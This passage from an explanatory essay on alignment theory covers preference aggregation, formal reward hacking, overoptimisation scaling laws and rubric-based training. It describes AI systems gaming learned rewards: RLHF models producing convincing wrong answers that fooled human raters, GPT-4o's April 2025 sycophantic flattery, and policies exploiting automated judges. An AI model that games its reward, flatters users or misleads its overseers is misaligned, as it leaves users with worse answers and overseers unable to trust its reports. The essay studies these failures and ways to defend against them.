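Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad such losses can get. They define

distortion = highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve / average utility that the trained policy achieves

and take the worst case over all possible groups of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 5 means that, for some group, users get on average only a fifth of what they could have had.

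In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and prefers A to B with probability σ(k × (utility of A − utility of B)). A larger k makes choices follow utilities more reliably. At k = 10, a person chooses the answer with higher utility 73% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1 and 99% of the time when they differ by 0.5.

Some loss is unavoidable when each person makes only one comparison. Suppose k = 10 and one answer in a large set is special. About 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from the special answer and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. The small group nearly always chooses the special answer and the large group chooses it 47.5% of the time, so overall the special answer wins exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. No method can identify the special answer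 from these comparisons, even though its average utility is five times as high as any other's.

The lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is

(k / 2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

which is about 1.08 at k = 1 and 5 at k = 10. The results for large k are:

| Method | Distortion with no limit on changing the policy | Distortion when the policy must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
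| Best possible | about k/2 | about k/2 |
| Nash learning | about k/2 | about k/2 |
| RLHF | at least about k, at most about k²/4 | can grow exponentially with k, or without any bound |

Nash learning from human feedback, the method that comes out best, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average when people compare an answer from each, rather than giving each answer a score. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. Any method that ranks by score has to contradict one of these majorities or score all three answers equally, whereas Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats every other by majority, Nash learning always gives that answer.

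The table lists worst-case guarantees, not typical results. RLHF's exponential losses arise when the mix of answers people compare differs greatly from the mix the starting policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. They also analyse one prompt at a time, with unlimited comparisons and the same k for everyone. Above all, average utility is meaningful only if one person's 0.5 is worth as much as another's. The theory assumes this, but ratings and choices can't establish it.

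More information from each person would help distinguish indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain conditions on how preferences are structured.

### Average, separate or ask for reasons

Developers can't use better statistics to decide what to do when raters sincerely disagree about what is good. Averaging the ratings produces the single answer a decision needs, gives every rater a say, and partly cancels out careless errors. But moral disagreements don't cancel out as careless errors do. If 40% of raters think animal suffering matters a great deal and 60% think it doesn't matter, the average gives it moderate weight, which none of them believes is right. The weight would also change if the developer recruited different raters. A defender of averaging can answer that people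 who must live with the same outcome often settle on a compromise that nobody would have chosen alone, as they do with taxes.

Another option is to model groups separately and give each what it prefers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion guarantee to many groups at once, even if they overlap. Overlap makes this harder because a young parent who works from home, for example, belongs to several groups but can receive only one answer. The method keeps a separate mixture of answers for each group and blends the mixtures of all the groups a person belongs to.

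They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random. Ordinary Nash learning, which trains one policy for everybody, therefore left some group worse off than a random choice would have.

Coffee is an easy case because everyone can have their own cup. The town can build only one thing, and when an outcome is shared like this, someone still has to decide how to combine the separate scores. Choosing the groups is also a problem. Raj tested six personal characteristics, including age, education and politics, and found that only gender was reliably related to how people used the scale. Even gender explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. Fitting a model to each person avoids choosing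 groups, but Halpern and colleagues warn that it may reinforce the views people already hold.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject both averaging and voting on values. They argue that many disagreements come from people's different circumstances, and that averaging discards what some people have learned from experience. Their alternative is a moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations. They built one with 500 Americans:

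1. Each participant chose one of three difficult questions, such as what a chatbot should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. GPT-4 interviewed them about what they would pay attention to in answering. It turned slogans such as "Abortion is murder" into "values cards", which list concrete considerations, for example whether an answer helps the girl find people with more life experience.
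3. GPT-4 wrote stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. The graph includes a link when a majority agreed.
4. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, ranked the values. A value gains more from beating a highly ranked value than from beating an obscure one.

The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle. Most participants (89%) thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. "Informed Autonomy", the value most common among women who had had or considered an abortion, rose towards the top as more people took part. It slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes.

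The main weakness is that GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom, so the votes may partly measure how persuasive GPT-4 was. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and they don't know whether the method would work across very different cultures. They left about 4% of value conflicts unresolved, and they still suggest voting or separate models for conflicts in which one side must lose.

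The graph also doesn't score outcomes. Klingefjord and colleagues propose training a system on it by finding the highest-ranked value for each situation and having people or a language model rate how well each answer follows that value. Two raters could agree that autonomy matters most, and one could still rate an answer 80 while the other rates it 50.

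## How optimising a learned score exploits its errors

The sixth assumption is that a score stays accurate when developers train a system to raise it. Every learned score is wrong about some outcomes, and a search for the highest-scoring outcomes is especially likely to find those scored too high.

### When a proxy can be gamed

Reward gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the proxy while the true value fails to rise or falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this can happen. Let J(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if two of the available policies, π and π′, satisfy

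J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Switching from policy π to policy π′ can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no pair of policies allows this, the two rewards are called unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although cleaning those two is worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe, provided the robot's policy is just a list of the rooms it will clean.

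That safety disappears if the robot can also choose at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. The true value averages 1.5 and the proxy 0.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises to 1 and the true value falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that choose actions with any probabilities), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. A useful but imperfect proxy is therefore always hackable.

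The proof relies on total reward being a weighted sum. The weight on the reward for each action in each situation is how often the policy takes that action there, with later occurrences counting for less if the future is discounted. If we plot policies on a map by these frequencies, the total for each reward function rises steadily in one fixed direction. Suppose the proxy rises to the north and the true value rises slightly east of north. Moving a long way west and a short way north then raises the proxy and lowers the true value. Such a move exists whenever the two directions differ and there is room to move in every direction.

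### Restricting the set of policies

The theorem still holds if we allow only policies whose proxy score is close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. So the problem is not limited to bad policies that a competent training method would never produce.

The result changes when there are finitely many policies, for example when the robot must choose one fixed action for each situation. A safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward then always exists. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward into another that reverses the order of two policies. The two policies must tie before their order flips, and a proxy that only turns a preference into a tie is safe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds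 the missing condition that the policies must not all lie on one line of the map. If they do, a reward function can only rank them in one order, in the reverse order or as all equal.

This theorem shows only that some safe proxy exists. A developer who fits a reward model to ratings has no particular reason to expect a safe one.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is also strict, since it counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the two disagree only about policies that training would never reach. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if the dishwashing score would undervalue that. Training on a hackable proxy therefore won't necessarily go wrong, but an imperfect proxy can't guarantee that it won't, so a developer who wants a guarantee must limit the policies or the amount of optimisation.

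Systems that pursue outcomes have a second weakness, because they must predict what their actions will lead to. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to errors in these predictions, and finds that exploitable errors are essentially unavoidable in large sets of policies too. Restricting the system to finitely many policies doesn't guarantee a safe imperfect model here. The paper derives a limit on how far ahead a system can plan if we tolerate small mistakes in the ranking. So even with a perfect score for outcomes, a system could choose an action because it wrongly predicts a wonderful result.

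### A rare answer that takes over

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. The true value of an answer is the probability that it is acceptable. The reward model has also picked up a spurious feature that raters happened to reward, so that

proxy score = 0.6 × true value + 0.4 × spurious feature

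| Answer | Share before training | True value | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The third answer is the worst but has the highest score. Gans shows that its share approaches 100% as the penalty for drifting from the starting policy approaches zero. We can calculate the shares for a penalty of strength β by again multiplying each starting share by e^(score/β) and rescaling.

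| Penalty β | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| none | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Training helps at first because it mostly replaces the second answer with the first. Once the second answer has almost disappeared, the only way to raise the score further is to replace the first answer with the third. The average proxy score rises all the way down the table, so a developer couldn't tell from that column alone when to stop training.

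### Why accuracy on ordinary outputs is not enough

The reward model in this example would pass most tests. It correctly orders about 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the starting policy, because the third answer rarely appears. If that answer were a hundred times rarer, with a starting share of 0.02%, the reward model would order more than 99.9% of pairs correctly, and a rater would see the bad answer about once in 5,000 samples.

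This extra rarity gives little protection. The balance between the third answer and the first is

share of answer 3 / share of answer 1 = (ratio of their starting shares) × e^(0.02/β)

In the original example, the two answers become equally common at β = 0.0063. If the bad answer starts out a hundred times rarer, this happens at β = 0.0026. Making the penalty about 2.4 times weaker therefore cancels the hundredfold reduction, because the formula depends exponentially on the score.

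In general, training a reward model weights each error by how often raters saw that kind of output, while training a policy weights it by how often the new policy produces that kind of output. If no output becomes more than c times as common as before, the average size of the error grows by at most a factor of c. At β = 0.005 in the table, the third answer's share has grown from 2% to 69%, so c is about 35. Without a limit on c, a small average error on the training data does not guarantee a small average error on the policy's outputs.

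Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same mechanism in language models. Strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality. They add that any evaluator reduces many considerations to one number, so very different outputs can receive the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument might both get the top score, and the fabricated one is often easier to produce.

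### Curves of overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is the part of training in which the proxy keeps rising but the true value falls, as in the lower rows of the table. Measuring it requires repeated checks against the true value, and collecting enough human judgements for that is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. They treated its scores as the truth, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller proxy models on 90% of them.

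They then optimised against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In Gans's example, best-of-100 sampling would pick the bad answer 87% of the time, because the hundred answers would probably include it at least once.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The average gold score, measured from its starting level, followed

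best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The a term represents the initial gain and the b term the loss that eventually overtakes it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for instance, it peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and the whole gain is gone when d reaches 5. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1).

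Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then successfully predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The policy with 6 billion parameters didn't overoptimise more than the one with 1.2 billion, since their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

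Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. Then, on average,

true value above its mean = (proxy above its mean) × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, an output that scores 4 points above average has a true value about 2 points above average, so a higher proxy score still means a better output. The true value can fall as the proxy score rises only if the errors are related to the true value, as with Gans's third answer, or have a different distribution.

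*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score.

### Two revisions from 2026

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. No method trained on M comparisons can improve the average true value by more than

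s × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller of the two terms, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use all the information in the data. When the logarithm is smaller, moving further can't help, because the data contain no more information about which answers are best. A developer should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

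Because logarithms grow slowly, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons with p = 1 raises the ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. That is at most 37% more improvement from 500 times as much data.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. They picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could achieve. The square root of ln M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in these peaks. A plain logarithm did almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The formula predicts only the height of the peak, not how far the true value falls if training continues.

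In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied a newer kind of reward model, a language model that reads two answers and writes a verdict. They trained these models as judges of short stories and used the verdicts to train story-writing policies. Their gold model was a larger judge trained on Reddit users' votes for stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

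The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that gave only a verdict produced policies with a higher peak gold rating. Similarly, one reasoning judge trained a better policy at an earlier stage of its own training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than at a later stage, when it was 82.3%. Selecting a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test can therefore favour one that is worse for training.

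Two other results complicate the 2022 findings. With reasoning judges, the largest policy's gold rating peaked after about 130 training steps, a medium-sized one's after about 320, and the two smallest ones' near the end of the run. Larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, which Gao and colleagues had not seen. The weakest of five drift penalties also gave the highest gold rating, so the policies in that experiment had apparently not yet passed their peak.

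The gold model is the weak point of all these experiments, because it is only another learned score. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, when the policy trained by a verdict-only judge reached its peak gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. Few readers would consider such repetition good writing. When a different language model compared the best stories from the two types of judge, it preferred those from verdict-only training in just 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. A policy can evidently raise its gold rating in ways that also need to be checked against human readers' judgements.

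### Extreme errors and the drift penalty

The drift penalty is supposed to deter large departures from ordinary behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proxy equals the true value plus an error. The error has a heavy tail if its probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Wealth has a heavy tail, but human height has a light one, since nobody is ten times the average height.

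Suppose a policy behaves exactly as before except that, a fraction f of the time, it gives an output with an error of at least x. The average proxy score rises by about f × x. If such outputs originally had probability q, the KL divergence is roughly f × ln(f/q) − f. The results are very different for the two kinds of tail:

| Error x | Fraction f | Gain in proxy score | KL divergence if q = e^−x (light tail) | KL divergence if q = 1/x² (heavy tail) |
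|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | about 10 | about 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | about 10 | about 0.00015 |

With a light tail, extreme outputs are so rare that the penalty grows along with the gain. With a heavy tail, the policy can reach any average score with almost no penalty, by giving more extreme outputs less often. Nearly all its outputs are the same as before training, so the average true value hardly improves. The KL divergence is also tiny, which a developer would take as a sign of safety.

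Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty raises the average true value without limit if both the error and the true value have light tails, the error is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. Independence is a demanding condition, however. Gans's example has no extreme errors, but the policy still gets worse because the largest error belongs to the worst answer.

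The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B, would overrate. If a policy gave the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. But these were small models from 2023 that scored text. Many quantities in the world have heavy tails, so a score that depends on how many people benefit from an action might behave differently. The proof also shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, and training may not find them.

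### Four defences and where they fail

**Drift penalties.** In Gans's example, a penalty of about 0.03 gives the best result, and one six times weaker leaves the policy worse than before training. The right strength can't be determined from the proxy scores. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early, because the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. They also point out that a small, well-targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. This matters especially for outcomes, because one unusual action at the right moment can change everything that follows. Some researchers therefore propose penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches instead of changes in its actions. Kwa and colleagues reply that KL divergence has the same weakness with heavy tails when applied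 to situations.

**Ensembles and pessimism.** A developer can train several reward models and use the lowest score, or reduce the score by an amount that grows with the models' disagreement. If a second model gave Gans's third answer 0.3 instead of 0.64, using the lower score would remove that answer's advantage. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Banghua Zhu and two co-authors, in which a policy trained on the standard reward estimate can fail while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. The result holds only if the data cover the relevant outputs well enough.

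Ensembles work only where the models make different mistakes. If the raters rewarded the spurious feature, every model will learn to reward it and the models will all give the wrong score. Jacob Eisenstein and others state in the title of their paper, which Aouad and colleagues also cite, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Pessimism also lowers the score of anything unfamiliar, so a new treatment would lose points whether it was dangerous or better than the existing ones.

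**Choosing among the top fraction of ordinary outputs.** A quantiliser ranks the starting policy's outputs by score and picks at random from, say, the top 10%. No output can become more than ten times as common as before, so the average size of the error can grow at most tenfold. Ordinary training puts no such limit on c.

In Gans's example, the top half of the outputs contains all the third answers, and the rest are first answers. The third answer makes up 4% of that half, and the average true value is 0.88, which is higher than any drift penalty achieves. In the top 10%, the third answer's share is 20% and the average falls to 0.80. The top 2% contains only the third answer.

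The method therefore works best when the developer isn't very selective, but mild selection can't produce anything much better than the best of what the system already does. Even a tenfold increase in a rare error may be too much if that error is a disaster. The protection also weakens over a series of decisions. If a system picks from the top 10% at each of six steps, a particular sequence of actions can become a million times as common as before. Kwa and colleagues analyse a similar method, which accepts any output above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, raising the threshold eventually leaves the average true value no better than at the start.

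If no output can score above 1, a single extreme error can't dominate the average, and the heavy-tail problem disappears. But the developer has to bound the score of each output. Kwa and colleagues show that bounding only the average score fails. Once the average is high enough, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective, so the policy does better by reducing the drift penalty. It does this by returning to its original behaviour except for a very rare output with an enormous score.

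### Whether an ideal top point removes the incentive

A scale of ideality has a top, which suggests a stronger defence. If 100 means that the outcome is ideal, a system that has reached 100 can't gain by looking for strange outcomes that score higher, because there aren't any. On this view, gaming comes from open-ended scores, which can always go higher.

Gans's example already counts against this, since its proxy scores lie between 0 and 1 and the worst answer still wins. An example with patients shows why. Suppose 100 means leaving hospital with no lasting harm, and a system must choose between two plans:

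- Plan A is good treatment. It gives 95% of patients a full recovery, correctly scored at 100, and leaves 5% with complications, correctly scored at 40.
- Plan B discharges patients before their complications become visible. Their records look perfect, so all of them score 100, but the true average is 60.

Plan A averages 97 and plan B averages 100. No honest plan can beat plan B, and only one that never fails can match it. Real treatment nearly always falls short of the ideal for someone, but a false appearance of success can look ideal for everyone. The maximum score limits how far an outcome can be overrated, but a bad outcome can still be rated as ideal.

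Capping the scale reduces the false plan's advantage. Suppose the starting policy chooses plan A 99% of the time and plan B, the false plan, 1% of the time, and β is 1. With the cap, plan B's share rises to 17%. Without the cap, if plan B scored 150, its share would rise to practically 100%. But even with the cap, halving β to 0.5 raises plan B's share to 80%, so the cap doesn't prevent the problem at lower values of β.

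A lower ceiling on scores can work better than an ideal one. Capping every score in Gans's example at 0.6 makes the first and third answers tie, so they keep their original ratio of 49 to 2 under any nonzero penalty. As the penalty weakens, the average true value approaches 0.88 instead of falling to 0.40. The cap removes the incentive to favour the third answer because the first, a good answer, already reaches the ceiling.

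This doesn't carry over directly to the patients. If we cap each patient's score at 90, plan A averages 87.5 and plan B averages 90, so the false plan still wins. Plan A loses points for its 5% of failures under any ceiling above 40. The developer could instead accept any plan that averages at least 95 and choose among the acceptable plans as often as the starting policy would. Plan B's share then stays at 1%. But the system would also not favour plan A over a slightly worse plan that still averages 95 any more than the starting policy did, and if early discharge were already common in the hospital's records, it would remain just as common.

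## Cases in which raters, automated judges and moral scores were gamed

The early-discharge plan, in which patients' records looked perfect because nobody saw the complications, was an invented example. Real training runs have produced similar failures when the score came from human approval, a language model applying a rubric, or a model's own verdicts on moral arguments.

### Wrong answers that convinced people

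In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing. They chose two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote a program, which the researchers checked with a set of tests.

The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated a human rater, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

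35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes and could see the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Reward used in training | Change in how often people approved | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
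|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the task-specific training, the readers did worse than chance. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes before and after the training. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

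In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code. The reward models never received the passage, so they could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which was too little to answer the question in about 88% of cases, so it could raise its reward mainly by sounding convincing.

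Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on general preferences with a newer model, which received the whole passage and reasoned before answering. Reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy passed 70%. When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain all of the original result. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the other two set-ups, and they would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts to the text explained most of the programming result.

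In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published alongside their criticism, Wen and colleagues said that many companies have to cut long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check a long source.

Given this criticism, the experiment is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. But real people did accept more wrong answers after the training, so the experiment is still good evidence of what can happen when a score contains no information about the truth. A reward model for outcomes would have the same weakness if it scored a system's own reports of what it achieved.

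### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version pandered to users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

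OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

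For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If approval's weight rises to 0.4 and the primary signal's falls to 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The change in weights reverses the result even though both signals are as accurate as before and the thumbs ratings correctly record what users liked.

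The tests before release missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. OpenAI tried the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it based on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and usage. The automated test results also generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

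The thumbs data probably contributed, but OpenAI's account isn't enough to determine how much, because the company released several changes together, described its explanation as an early assessment and published no measurements. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up can record that someone enjoyed hearing that a risky plan was brilliant, but not that they regretted following it a month later.

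### Automated judges and their rubrics

Developers can try to avoid this by listing what a good answer must contain. In rubric-based training, a language model judges each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. For example, an answer that meets criteria worth 6 out of 8 points earns 0.75. But the judge can still make mistakes, and the list can be incomplete.

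Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known flaw to the reward to watch a model exploit it. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. Another checked the answer for a single irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a fixed layout or self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward if it found that feature. The difference between the rewards with and without this bonus measures how much the model gains from the flaw.

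They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions, and tried four features on each. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run. It tended to begin earlier when good answers already often contained the feature, probably because training then reinforced the feature along with the quality.

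The gaming also hurt the model's performance on a health benchmark. Ordinary training raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Some of the models that gamed their reward lost little or nothing on a general chatbot benchmark. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the automated judge for that benchmark gives higher scores for some of the same features. Because the researchers deliberately added a large bonus, the experiment shows how gaming develops but not how common it is.

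Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied mistakes that judges make without any such interference. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, three stronger models from different companies checked the answers against the same rubrics. The researchers then calculated

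exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but didn't at the previous check. If the newly credited criteria are worth 20 points in total, and the three stronger judges all reject criteria worth 13 of those points, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
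|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, about two thirds of the new credit was for things that none of the stronger judges could find in the answers. On a separate health benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

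GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made the same kinds in almost the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or matched only its general topic, and they gave credit for claims that an answer never made. A better judge therefore reduces this kind of gaming but doesn't eliminate it.

Checking every answer with three expensive models is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers were under the model without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. The gap tracked the stronger judges' scores closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the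 judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time those scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

A more accurate judge also can't make up for an incomplete rubric. After a model was trained with the more accurate judge, strong models preferred its answers to the original model's when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of its gains were on criteria that reward including something, which a longer answer with more claims is more likely to meet, even if some of the claims are false.

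### Hiding part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore ignore a random subset of the criteria, typically 30% or 50%, and choose a new subset at each step. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both answers keep half of their lead on average. But the lead on one criterion vanishes half the time, while the broader lead vanishes one time in sixteen. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than shortcuts. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

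GPT-4o-mini served as the judge during training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to questions from a benchmark not used in training. Without dropout, the medical score that Sonnet gave an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. Consistently overstrict grading by Sonnet would not explain why the gap widened or why its score fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

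| Share of criteria ignored | Medical: peak | Medical: late average | Medical: late gap | Science: peak | Science: late average | Science: late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

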